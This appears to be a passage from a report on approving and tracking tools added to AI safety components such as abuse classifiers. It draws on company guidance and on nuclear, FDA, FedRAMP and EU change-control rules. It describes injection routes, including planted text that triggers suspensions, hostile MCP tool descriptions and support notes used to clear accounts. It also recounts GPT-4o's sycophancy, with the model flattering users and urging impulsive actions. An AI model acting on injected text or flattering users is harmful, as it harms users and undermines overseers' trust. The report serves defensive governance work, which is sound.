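Message history and the link check might each pass review if it were the only new tool. Together, they give the component all three properties of the lethal trifecta, so whichever is added second needs a review of the combination, even if it is the simpler tool. Preventing the model from choosing or writing the links removes the most obvious way to leak the history.

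The suspension tool needs the closest examination. An attacker could plant text that gets a rival's account suspended, even if the component can't read private data. Under Ayzenberg's definition, the account system is sensitive, so the component would have properties A, B and C. It should therefore only propose suspensions and leave the decision to staff. A short suspension that ends automatically would do less harm if it were wrong, but it would still break the Rule of Two if nobody approved it. The change also belongs in AWS's highest tier because it both increases autonomy and modifies a guardrail. The product reviewer has to consider how a wrong suspension would harm a user, who might lose contacts or paid services before an appeal succeeds.

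Rewording a tool's description may change a component's verdicts, because the model reads the description in every case. Yet it might be classed as a minor wording change, which is in AWS's lowest tier. Suppose an engineer changes "returns the account's age in days" to "returns the account's age, a good sign of trustworthiness". The code and the data stay the same, but the component may start clearing more messages from old accounts. Known cases should be run with both descriptions, and if the verdicts differ, the product review should go further.

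A change to a tool's description needs no security review if the operator's own staff wrote the new wording and nothing else changed. If an outside MCP server supplies the description, the new wording could contain hostile instructions. Trail of Bits, a security company, offers software that records a server's configuration on first use, checks tool descriptions and requires manual approval for updates. This would detect a later change, but someone still has to read the original description because it could already be hostile.

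A wider credential is the easiest change to miss, because the tool's name, code and description stay the same. AWS's tiers do not mention credentials, but OpenAI's guidance covers this case by calling for a new review when an agent gains access to more data. The security reviewer should ask why the tool needs the wider access and what an attacker who controlled it could now read.

A change that widens a tool's access may need product review as well as security review, because the same query can return different results. In Cloudflare's 2025 outage, according to btw.media, a query that helped to build a file for the bot detection system did not specify which database it wanted, and it started returning duplicate rows when engineers granted explicit access to underlying tables. An engineer could reasonably have classified that change as routine database work. The operator can check for this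 problem by running the tool's lookup on the same accounts with the old and new credentials. If the results match, including for unusual accounts, security review is enough.

### Cases the procedure leaves unclear

The phrase "change state" could include the component's own records. If the component flags an account and later uses that flag as evidence, one successful injection can affect many verdicts. A log that only staff read seems less risky, although it might influence an appeal. A reasonable rule is to count any record that a later decision will use as a state change, but an operator may not know every system that reads its logs.

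Untrusted content also varies in how easily outsiders can influence it. Outsiders can write whatever they like in a message, but can influence a count of confirmed violations only by persuading staff. The procedure sends both to security review because outsiders can influence both, but it doesn't indicate how much it is safe to rely on either. The reviewer has to estimate how much effort an attack would take and what it would achieve.

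A series of small additions can be hard to classify too. An operator might add an account's age, country, payment status and number of contacts in four separate changes, each with a short security review. Together, the fields form a detailed profile of the user. Under Step 1, the last reviewer sees all four fields, but the step doesn't establish when the combination is sensitive enough for a full review.

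Removing a tool usually reduces what an attacker can reach, in which case a product review is probably enough. If the tool was the component's only way to recognise a particular attack, removing it also creates a security weakness, so the change needs both reviews. OpenAI recommends having an emergency way to disable a risky capability, and waiting for either review could defeat its purpose. An operator could disable the tool first and review the weaker component immediately afterwards, but would have to decide whether to hold messages or let them through during that review.

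## Who approves a new tool, and what happens when reviewers disagree?

Published guidance assigns approval of an agent's new tool to a security team, a review board, two approvers or a single official, depending on the company. None of this guidance deals separately with tools for safety components. OpenAI and Anthropic publish who decides whether a model's risks are acceptable, but OpenAI's governance framework and the main text of Anthropic's safety policy don't name anyone who must approve a new tool for a classifier that guards the model. The division of roles below is therefore an inference from general guidance.

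### Six roles

A new tool for a safety component involves at least six roles, though in a small company one person may hold several of them.

| Role | Could decide | Should leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Tool's owner, who maintains the lookup or service | Whether the component's team may use the tool, and on what terms | Whether the tool suits a safety component |
| Safety component's owner, who answers for its verdicts | Whether to propose the tool, how the model uses it and when to remove it | Whether their own proposal passes review |
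| Security reviewer | Whether to refuse the tool, or to require a narrower credential or fewer fields | Whether better verdicts justify the cost |
| Privacy reviewer | Whether the component may use each item of personal data for this purpose | Whether the data improves the verdicts |
| Responsible AI reviewer | Whether the remaining errors fall too heavily on one group of users | Whether an attacker could exploit the tool |
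| Product or business owner | Whether the benefit justifies the delay, the cost and the remaining false flags | Whether to accept a security or privacy risk that falls on users |

The tool's owner has a role in approval even if the tool is an internal lookup. For example, the team that runs an accounts database may plan to rename a field without knowing that an abuse classifier depends on it. Asking that team for permission at least lets them know that the classifier exists.

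The product owner may have a conflict of interest. False flags annoy paying customers, while missed abuse often harms people who don't use the product and so don't appear in its figures. An owner whose targets are growth and customer satisfaction may favour a tool that makes the component more lenient. The owner understands the problems false flags cause, which is a reason to involve them, but the possible conflict is a reason not to give them the only vote.

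### How Microsoft, AWS and ServiceNow assign the decision

Microsoft advises organisations to specify in advance who evaluates a new MCP server. It suggests the security team, platform engineering (the team that runs the software other teams build on) or a joint review board. The evaluators should ask what data the server can access, how it authenticates and what audit trail it can provide. The answers would help a security reviewer but wouldn't show whether the server's tools improve an agent's decisions. Microsoft's list of possible evaluators also omits product owners.

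AWS has nearly the opposite gap, because its approvers for the riskiest changes include a technical lead and a business owner but no named security reviewer. Combining the two lists would give an operator both kinds of reviewer.

AWS also warns against asking people to approve a change without telling them what it must achieve, because their decisions become inconsistent. For a safety component, the criteria could be that recall on known violations doesn't fall, that outsiders can't write to any field the model reads, and that the component still works when the tool fails.

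ServiceNow, which sells software for managing business processes, gives the decision to one official, the AI steward. In ServiceNow's *MCP server approval workflow* (2025), the steward takes each new server through three phases. "Assess" consists of an architecture review, a risk assessment and a stakeholder review. In "Build and Test", staff try the server outside the application, for example by running a test agent that uses it and checking the output. "Deploy" makes the server available. The steward marks each phase complete and can later pause the server's traffic.

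The instructions don't specify who carries out the reviews, so the software may allow one person to assess, test and approve a server. They describe what the software lets a steward do, which is weak evidence of how its customers divide the work.

Approving a whole server at once can be too coarse. In an April 2026 post, *Your Agents Trust Every Tool They're Given. Should They?*, ServiceNow employee MdKamranA gives the example of a payroll server with one tool that shows a pay slip and another that changes where an employee's wages go. A steward who approves the server approves both. The post announced a coming feature that would let stewards enable the first tool and leave the second disabled. ServiceNow's gateway would then block calls to the disabled tool.

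The announcement also described a scanner that looks for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and disables suspicious tools. The steward could override the scanner for business reasons, and later scans would not reverse the override, so one person could overrule a security finding for a long time. The announcement doesn't explain whether an override would survive a change to the tool's description. For a safety component, it would be safer if each override needed a security reviewer's agreement and ended whenever the description changed.

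### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks cover

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards a powerful model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The group can recommend deployment, further evaluation or stronger protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. It can also approve the threat models behind the safeguards itself.

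This arrangement may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still mentions the advisory group and the board committee. It says OpenAI evaluates models and safeguards during research, internal use and public release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. But operators often add tools to components already in public use, when no model is changing stage.

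OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, comes closer to covering such a change. For models under the EU AI Act, OpenAI commits to updating its report on a model if something materially undermines the reasons for accepting the model's risks, such as an integration into OpenAI's systems that materially increases risk. A tool that weakened an important safeguard might meet that test. But the framework has no rule on tools for safeguards, and updating the report would not amount to approving the tool.

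Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keeping the classifiers that guard against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as its first version, though the details may change. The policy would therefore allow a new lookup if the classifier remained as hard to defeat, but the main text doesn't name anyone who must check this before the lookup goes live.

The policy also requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The company must either keep its safeguards as the report describes them or track noteworthy changes and report them, generally in a later report. It must also try hard to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase risk. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee responsible for carrying out the policy, makes judgement calls on its interpretation, which would include whether a new lookup is "noteworthy".

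In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) published a non-binding description of its planned security controls, which included having the Security team review infrastructure changes. A lookup with a new credential and network connection could count as an infrastructure change, but a reworded tool description probably wouldn't. The plan is weak evidence of current practice because Anthropic presented it as an intention.

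All these frameworks deal with extreme harms. OpenAI's governance framework, for instance, covers risks such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. A lookup for a bioweapons classifier could fall within its scope, but most abuse classifiers, such as spam filters, deal with less severe harms that it doesn't cover. Operators of those classifiers have to look for approval rules in ordinary engineering and product policies, which companies seldom publish.

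### When good metrics outweighed testers' doubts

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of releasing a model update despite reviewers' doubts. The April 2025 update made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of check before a release. Staff ran the model on stored test sets, experts tried it by hand, safety evaluations tested for dangerous behaviour, and a small share of users received the new version in an A/B test. The safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. Tests for problems such as deception served more to track progress than to block a release.

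The stored tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI did not specifically test for before deployment. OpenAI launched the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began fully restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

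Willison (2025) concluded that OpenAI's biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the hands-on testers. That describes the decision fairly, but a rule that testers always have the final say would be hard to defend on this evidence, because their doubts were vague and OpenAI doesn't say how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well.

OpenAI made a more limited change. It promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch and to treat problems with things like hallucination, deception and personality as grounds for blocking the launch. It committed to blocking launches based on qualitative evidence or indirect measurements, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.

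The case involved an update to a model that talks to users, but a new tool for a safety component could produce the same conflict between numbers and judgement. Suppose a trial of `get_account_history` reduces complaints, but an investigator who has read a sample of the verdicts thinks the classifier has become too lenient with old accounts. The drop in complaints can't settle the disagreement, because abusers don't complain when the classifier lets them through. The organisation should hold the release while staff test the classifier on known violations from old accounts. If it catches as many as it did without the tool, the release can continue.

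OpenAI also suspects that several changes to GPT-4o, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together contributed to the problem. Approving each of a component's tools separately could miss a similar interaction. A reviewer therefore needs the power to object to the whole component, even if every tool has passed.

### A veto or one accountable owner?

A veto lets a reviewer stop a change without persuading anyone else. In the GPT-4o case, the checks that could block a release mainly covered malicious use, which wasn't the problem. This supports giving product reviewers some power to stop a release as well. But a tester with only a vague feeling that something was wrong might not have used a veto.

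Adding reviewers with vetoes also makes it more likely that a sound tool is blocked. If each reviewer wrongly refused 5% of sound tools (an invented figure) and their mistakes were unrelated, two reviewers with vetoes would block about 10% and five would block about 23%. If a blocked tool would have helped catch abuse, the abuse continues. Five reviewers may also each check less carefully than a single reviewer would, because each can assume that someone else has examined the difficult part.

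A single accountable owner can decide faster and cannot blame a committee for a bad decision. But that person has to judge matters outside their expertise, often using evidence from the team that wants the tool, and may be under pressure to release it.

Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on whether the risk assessment in a Risk Report is adequate and on any plans that follow from it. The policy doesn't set out what happens if the two disagree. Internal reviewers' comments go to both of them with the report, and then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. A reviewer's objection can therefore reach people above those who overruled it.

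The level of approval also depends on the argument for going ahead. If Anthropic's case relies heavily on the claim that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and the trust must approve the report themselves. An operator could adopt a similar rule for safety components. The component's usual approvers could approve a tool that passes every test, but someone more senior would have to approve one justified only by the claim that the old classifier was no better.

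Anthropic's employees can also report suspected breaches of the policy, anonymously if they wish, and the company must let them report to someone other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. This would help a reviewer who believed a change had made a classifier less robust than the policy requires, but it would be of little use to one who only thought a lookup was a bad idea.

For a safety component, the most workable arrangement is probably to give reviewers a few narrow vetoes and leave all other trade-offs to one named, accountable person. Security reviewers could refuse a tool if an outsider can use it to cause serious harm and no reliable control prevents this. Privacy reviewers could refuse a use of personal data that the operator has not disclosed. The person deciding the rest would have targets for both missed abuse and false flags. If that person overrules an objection, the risk profile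 should record the objection, the reasons for overruling it and a review date.

Many disagreements are about one part of a tool's design, and reviewers can settle them by changing that part. For example, the product team might want to use support notes to recognise approved security testers, while the security reviewer objects that customers can influence the notes. A yes-or-no field set by a few trained employees could satisfy both. They might still disagree about how many employees should be able to set the field, but the accountable owner can decide that without giving up either reviewer's main aim.

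### Do approvers stop paying attention?

Adding approvers helps only if they examine what they approve. Users of Claude Code approved roughly 93% of its permission prompts, and Anthropic reports that they paid less attention to each one the more prompts they saw. This fatigue appeared within weeks of the product's launch.

A high approval rate doesn't prove inattention, because most of the actions may have been harmless. Suppose a review board receives 100 requests, seven of which are unsafe. A careful board that refuses those seven approves 93%, but so does a careless board that refuses seven at random and, on average, catches fewer than one of the unsafe requests. Telling the two boards apart requires knowing which requests were unsafe. Anthropic's later test, in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, is therefore stronger evidence of inattention than the 93%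 figure, even though the test's setting was artificial.

Reviewing a tool's design also differs from answering permission prompts. A user decides on one action in a few seconds, in the middle of work they want to finish, while a design reviewer can spend hours on a proposal, ask for tests and consult colleagues. But a reviewer's mistake can affect every later use of the tool, whereas a user's approval may cover a single command. The 93% figure is a reason for concern about processes that produce many similar requests, such as a weekly queue of small credential changes, but it is weak evidence about a review that happens twice a year.

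Anthropic first responded by asking users for permission less often. It put the agent in a sandbox that lets it write within its workspace but blocks the network by default, which reduced permission prompts by 84%. An operator could similarly agree on fixed limits for a class of lookups, such as tools that return only numbers from the operator's own database using a read-only credential. Reviewers would then check whether a new tool stays within those limits and focus on tools that don't. The product team would still have to test how each lookup affects verdicts.

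Anthropic also found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupted the agent more often while it was working. They seem to have moved their attention from individual requests to the agent's behaviour. Reviewers of safety components could similarly spend less time on routine requests and more on reading samples of live verdicts. Sampling would be a poor substitute for reviewing a tool that can suspend accounts or send data out, since the harm may occur before anyone sees a sample.

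Approvers also need to understand the decision they are making. Anthropic argues that office workers shouldn't have to judge complex shell commands, and that administrators should set a fixed boundary for them instead. By the same reasoning, a business owner who signs off on the scope of a database credential adds little protection. The business owner should approve the expected number of false flags, and the security reviewer should approve the credential.

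### Slow approvers and emergencies

AWS warns that a change which waits several days for an absent approver may be dropped or may bypass the process. It suggests approving low-risk changes automatically after a timeout, but a new tool is at least medium-risk in its scheme and would go to a backup approver instead. The operator of a safety component should therefore never treat an approver's silence as consent.

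The backup approver needs the same expertise as the person they replace. If the only security reviewer is on holiday and the backup is another product manager, the change has two signatures but no security review. A small company may have to arrange an outside reviewer in advance or accept that some tools will wait.

An emergency needs a faster approval process. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI reduced the harm with a quick change to the system prompt, then took about a day to complete the full rollback so that it could keep the service stable and avoid new problems. Holding suspicious messages could similarly give an operator time to review a new tool properly.

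If a tool is needed urgently, an on-call security reviewer could approve it temporarily, with a credential that expires automatically. If somebody has to remember to withdraw the credential, an emergency tool can easily become permanent. The engineer who built the tool shouldn't approve it, even at night, because a second person may notice an obvious mistake in a few minutes.

AWS recommends rolling back a released change automatically if it falls below a quality threshold, and testing the rollback procedure every quarter. For a safety component, the threshold has to include performance on known violations as well as complaints, delay and false flags.

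Some people will still bypass the process, especially if the normal review takes weeks. A gateway that blocks every tool without a recorded approval makes this harder, but someone has to be able to override it in an emergency. The operator should count these overrides and compare the reasons for them. If one team repeatedly uses the emergency override for ordinary changes, the normal review may be too slow for that team's decisions. Punishing the team without shortening the review would give it a reason to hide the next change.

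## How do regulated industries decide which changes need prior approval?

Companies seldom publish their rules for when a new tool can go live without permission, but regulators publish theirs. Four official tests, for US nuclear plants, AI medical devices, government cloud services and high-risk AI systems in the EU, separate the changes an operator may make alone from those that need approval, notice or a new assessment. Regulators did not write these tests for abuse classifiers or agents that approve other agents' actions, so applying them to such components below is an inference, except where a rule covers the component directly.

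### Nuclear plants: eight reasons to ask first

The US nuclear rule 10 CFR 50.59 depends on a document called the final safety analysis report. It describes the plant's equipment and procedures, the accidents its designers analysed and the methods they used. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes, tests, and experiments*, an operator may change what the report describes without a licence amendment if the technical specifications in its licence can stay the same and the change meets none of eight criteria. The operator needs an amendment from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first if the change would:

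1. make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make equipment important to safety more than minimally more likely to malfunction;
3. make the consequences of an accident in the report more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. make possible a type of accident that the report does not cover;
6. make possible a malfunction with a result that the report does not cover;
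7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material;
8. depart from a method of evaluation that the safety analysis relies on.

The operator applies this test itself. It must write down why the change needs no amendment and keep records of changes to the plant until the licence ends. It must also send the NRC a summary of its changes at least every 24 months, so the regulator may first read about a wrong decision long after the change.

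Under the eighth criterion, an operator may alter part of an evaluation method only if the results stay essentially the same or become more cautious, and may switch to another method only if the NRC has approved it for that use. Suppose the team behind an abuse classifier adds a lookup and, in the same month, replaces its test set of known violations with an easier one. Recall might appear to rise even if the lookup made the classifier worse. By analogy with the nuclear rule, the new test set would need separate approval.

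Part 53, another set of US reactor rules, adds a criterion that would suit AI products. According to CustomsMobile's copy of the text, a change needs prior approval if it would cause more than a minimal decrease in "defense in depth", the use of several layers of protection. For example, if an abuse classifier and a separate fraud monitor both came to depend on the same accounts database, one outage would weaken both, even if each had passed its own review.

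### Medical devices: approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets device manufacturers seek approval for changes they have not yet made. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the manufacturer's application to market the device. The manufacturer can then make each change in the plan without another submission.

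The plan does not give the manufacturer general permission to update the device. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* reports that the guidance also explains which modifications still require a new submission and which labelling and quality-system obligations apply.

An AI company could use the same idea internally. Reviewers might approve a plan that lets the product team add up to three lookups to an abuse classifier. Each would return a single number from the operator's own database, using a read-only credential. The team would have to run every new version on the same known violations and harmless conversations, show that recall had not fallen, and check that the classifier still worked without the lookup. An account-age lookup would fit this plan, but one that returned support notes would not.

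The impact assessment would have to cover all three lookups together. A plan to "add tools as needed" would be of little use, because reviewers cannot assess the impact of a tool that nobody has described.

### Government cloud services: notice instead of permission

FedRAMP is the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, a guide to its older process, defines a significant change as one "likely to substantively affect the security or privacy posture of a system". Under that process, agency officials had to review and approve changes, except routine ones. The current rules, in FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), mostly require notice instead. The provider sorts each significant change into one of four types.

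| Type | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | Refreshing an access token or installing an ordinary patch | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal customer data to new services | Give notice within 10 business days after finishing |
| Transformative | Adding an AI capability that affects federal customer data in a new way, such as through a new third-party service | Give notice 30 business days before starting and again 10 days before, then report after finishing and after verification |
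| Certification class change | Moving the service to another certification class | Undergo a new assessment |

FedRAMP launched this edition in June 2026. Providers can already adopt it, and those with an existing certification must follow it from 1 January 2027, subject to a grace period.

An agency notified of a transformative change has about six weeks to reconsider its use of the service, but it cannot veto the change. FedRAMP can require a provider under a corrective action plan to get approval before making changes. Otherwise, the main check on providers is that they must keep auditable records of how they classified each change and include an impact analysis and the approver's name in every notice.

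In an emergency, the provider may make even a transformative change without advance notice, but must afterwards supply all the usual material and complete the assessment.

Some examples need care. Refreshing a token, for instance, is routine only if the new token allows no more than the old one did.

FedRAMP's rules could apply directly to an AI company's safety component if the component is part of a certified service. The other three tests are less likely to apply directly.

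### What counts as a safety component under the EU AI Act?

The EU changed its legal definition of a safety component in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a safety component is a part of a product or AI system that either fulfils a safety function or would endanger the health and safety of people or property if it failed. A part fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce such risks. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, determines that purpose.

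The amended Act excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as user assistance, efficiency, automation or quality control, unless a failure would endanger health and safety.

Many moderation components would not meet this definition. A spam filter protects users from nuisance, and a filter for copyrighted text protects a legal right. A classifier that detects suicidal messages or attempts to make a biological weapon comes much closer, because its purpose is to prevent physical harm. An agent that reviews a coding agent's actions may stop it from deleting a customer's files, but it is unclear from the definition whether files count as "property".

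The Act's main duties apply to high-risk AI systems, so a component that meets the definition may still not be subject to them. One high-risk group is AI in products, such as medical devices, that are covered by certain EU product laws and need an independent assessment. The other is AI for listed uses, including recruitment, education and safety components in critical infrastructure. A general chat service normally belongs to neither group, so the high-risk rules probably wouldn't cover its suicide-risk classifier, though they might cover a similar classifier inside a medical device.

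This reading could change because the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on high-risk classification and modification in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) from CERRE, a Brussels research centre. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series, though CERRE attributes the views to the author alone.

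The 2026 amendments also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A high-risk system on the market by the relevant date generally comes under these duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Adding a new tool could be such a change, so an operator who adds one might bring an old system under the Act.

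### When does a change require a new EU assessment?

Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks whether the system meets the requirements of the EU AI Act. A substantial modification is a later change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Recital 128 of the Act gives a change of software architecture as an example.

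*Article 43* of the EU AI Act, as published online by the European Commission, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider carries out this assessment through internal controls, without outside approval. Biometric systems sometimes need an independent assessor, and AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the relevant product law.

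The Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance, but only for systems that continue to learn after release. This exemption probably does not cover an added tool, such as a new database, because an engineer connects the tool rather than the model adapting automatically.

A provider could also describe a future lookup in the first assessment and assess it before release, because the definition of substantial modification excludes changes foreseen or planned in that assessment. CERRE observes that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad one takes more work at the start but leaves fewer changes that need a new assessment.

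The amended Act also requires an outside company that supplies tools or services for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Tools and services offered to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt. If a high-risk system used an outside link-reputation service, this rule would give the system's provider a reason to ask how the service reaches its ratings and when it changes them.

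### One lookup through four tests

Suppose each of the four tests applied to the invented abuse classifier, which so far reads only text and has a complete risk profile. The operator is considering two versions of `get_account_history`. The first returns an account's age and number of confirmed violations, and the classifier falls back on the text alone if the lookup fails. The second also returns support notes and has no fallback.

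| Test | Two numbers, with a fallback | Support notes, without a fallback |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear rule | May proceed if errors rise no more than minimally and no new kind of failure is possible | Needs permission, because a user could influence the verdict through the notes |
| FDA plan | May proceed if an approved plan describes such lookups and this one passes the plan's tests | Falls outside a plan limited to numbers, so the manufacturer must check whether it needs a new submission |
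| FedRAMP | Probably adaptive, with notice afterwards | Probably transformative if the notes contain federal customer data, with notice beforehand |
| EU AI Act | No new assessment if the first one planned for the lookup, or if compliance and purpose are unaffected | New assessment if the change was unplanned and weakens accuracy or resistance to attack enough to affect compliance |

Each test compares the lookup with an earlier written description of the system, and a new kind of failure, data use or purpose matters more than the amount of code that changed. A read-only credential would not be enough for the lookup to pass any of them. Depending on the test, the lookup might then need a regulator's permission, six weeks' notice or an assessment that the provider carries out itself.

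The result also depends on how specifically the risk profile describes failures. If the profile lists only "missed abuse" and "false alarm", almost any problem with the lookup fits a known type, and the fifth and sixth nuclear criteria will rarely apply. If it lists "a user clears their own account through text in our records" as a separate type, reviewers can easily see whether the lookup makes that failure possible. An operator that borrows the nuclear test therefore needs a risk profile detailed enough to distinguish such failures from the broader types.

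In all four regimes, the organisation that wants the change usually decides first which rule applies to it. That saves time, but gives a team under pressure a reason to call a large change small. A nuclear operator knows that its regulator will receive a summary, and a FedRAMP provider has to produce its records on request. When an AI company follows its own internal rule, nobody outside sees these decisions unless the company arranges it. A security reviewer from another team could examine a random sample of changes that product teams classified as minor.

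### How far does the analogy hold?

The nuclear criteria depend on knowing how the plant performed before the change. Many AI safety components lack a comparable record. If an operator measures a classifier's recall at 90% on 500 known violations, the margin of error is about 2.6 percentage points either way, so the operator would struggle to detect a one-point fall or define it as "more than minimal". Running the same cases through both versions gives a more precise comparison, but the operator still has to build a suitable test set before adding the first tool.

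CERRE notes that general-purpose AI systems usually have no initial conformity assessment that fixes an intended purpose, so a change can't be compared with an assessed baseline. If the provider adds tool use and planning, the system may begin to contribute to high-risk purposes that nobody deliberately deployed it for. A classifier that checks for one kind of abuse is easier to assess because its purpose is narrow, but an agent that investigates other agents and chooses its own lookups is more like the general-purpose systems CERRE describes.

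Engineers can often predict how a replacement pump will perform from its specifications, but it is harder to predict how a language model will respond to a new tool from the tool's description. In a test by She and colleagues, for example, harmless Wikipedia passages changed guardrail models' verdicts, although somebody judging the passages on paper would probably have called them a trivial addition. The operator of a safety component should therefore run the tests first and use the results to classify the change.

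The FDA's approach handles unpredictable behaviour better because the plan includes a method for validating each modification. The EU's 2026 regulation also lists unpredictable model behaviour among the risks that the high-risk requirements address. But validation can only find failures that the test cases reveal. If a plan worked well for a classifier with two numeric lookups, that would be weak evidence that it would work for the same classifier with a web search tool, whose results could contain almost anything.

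A change to one system can also cause problems in others that haven't changed. CERRE gives the hypothetical example of a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's surgical risk. Another uses that score to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set the threshold for alarms after surgery. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients and stays within its approved change plan. But the scores now mean something slightly different, so the alarm system may perform worse, even though its own software is unchanged and no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

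The same could happen at an AI company if an account monitor suspends users when a classifier gives them abuse scores above a fixed threshold. Adding a lookup tool might improve the classifier but also raise its scores, so the monitor would suspend more people. The nuclear rule handles this better than testing each component alone, because its criteria refer to accidents anywhere in the plant. An AI operator could get a similar benefit by assessing how every tool affects the risks of the whole product.

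Small changes can also accumulate. Under the nuclear rule, the safety report counts as including changes the operator has already evaluated, so the operator compares each new change with the latest version. The rule sets no separate limit on the total of many minimal increases. If ten tools each reduced a classifier's recall by half a percentage point, recall would fall from 90% to 85%, and a service with 1,000 violations a day would miss 50 more each day. An operator should therefore also compare each new version with the first version it approved.

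The nuclear criteria concern accidents and malfunctions, whose frequency engineers can often estimate from past failures, but AI safety components also face attackers. An attacker who discovers that support notes can clear an account will use them as often as this works, and may tell others. An estimate that such attacks are rare today is therefore a poor basis for calling the added risk minimal. The fifth criterion, which covers new types of accident, is a better model. An operator could require approval for any tool that gives outsiders a new way to influence a verdict, however unlikely an attack seems.

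## How are a component's tools checked against its risk assessment after approval?

A risk profile describes a safety component as it was when reviewers assessed it, but the component's tools can change afterwards. Drift is a difference between what an organisation approved and what is running. To detect it, the organisation can keep a registry of approved tools, with each tool's owner, version, permissions and review date, and compare the live tools with the registry.

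AWS and Microsoft publish general guidance on checking an agent's tools against its risk assessment after approval. Researchers have measured how often tools change and tested ways to detect those changes. This report infers that their guidance and results also apply to safety components. The extra registry fields and the reasons for reopening a risk profile suggested below are also inferences.

### What a registry entry records

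AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP03 Maintain approved tool registry with security assessments* recommends recording each tool's name, approved version, required permissions, data classification, security review date and expiry date. The first six rows of the table fill in those fields for the version of the invented `get_account_history` lookup that returns only an account's age and number of confirmed violations. The last four rows add fields that a safety component would need.

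| Field | Example entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | `get_account_history` | Is this tool on the list at all? |
| Approved version | 1.4 | Is the running code the code that reviewers examined? |
| Permissions | Read two fields of the accounts database | Has the credential become wider? |
| Data classification | Confidential customer data | Do the component's logs have suitable protection? |
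| Security review date | 2 September 2026 | What has changed since the review? |
| Expiry date | 2 March 2027 | Is the approval still valid? |
| Description and input schema | The exact approved text | Does the model still read what reviewers read? |
| Risk-profile assumptions | "Users cannot write any text that the lookup returns"; "the classifier works without the lookup" | Which parts of the risk profile would a change affect? |
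| Fallback | Text-only version, last tested on 20 August 2026 | What happens if the tool stops? |
| Product review | Error rates with and without the lookup, and the test cases used | Does the tool still improve verdicts? |

The assumptions field connects the registry to the risk profile. If an engineer wants the lookup to return notes from support staff as well, the entry shows that the change would make a written assumption false, which the engineer might not discover from the tool's code. Conversely, if staff find that abusers can get false violations onto a rival's record, they can search the registry for every tool whose approval assumed that those records were accurate.

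Written limits on what agents may do seem to be rare. In *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents*, Madatha (2026) examined 6,145 coding-agent configuration files in public code repositories. Fewer than 1% declared any permission limits, compared with 33% of the files that control automated builds and tests. Madatha calls this result only indicative, because the detection software was fragile and found just 31 genuine cases.

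A firmer result was that 10.1% of the files were exact copies of files in unrelated repositories. Copying would be risky in a tool registry too, because an operator who copied the lookup's entry from a customer support agent to an abuse classifier would also copy its assumptions, including ones that hold only when users have no reason to deceive the agent.

### Why the registry has to control the calls

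AWS warns against keeping the registry as a static document, because agents can then call unapproved tools directly. An engineer can connect a new tool without opening the document. AWS therefore recommends that the software that runs tool calls block any tool that isn't in the registry.

Organisations need an access policy and an independent check as well as a gateway that carries all tool calls. In AWS's product, a tool added to the gateway is immediately available to every agent that can reach the gateway, so a separate policy has to deny all calls by default and permit particular agents to use particular tools. AWS also recommends an independent check that compares deployed agents with the registry and raises an alert when they differ. For a safety component, that check could reveal that an engineer had bypassed the gateway during an emergency.

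AWS recommends removing a tool once it passes its review date, which gives owners a reason to renew approvals on time. Automatic expiry is harder to apply to a safety component because cutting off a lookup, as with an emergency switch, has to return the component to its tested fallback. The owner should also get a warning weeks before the approval expires.

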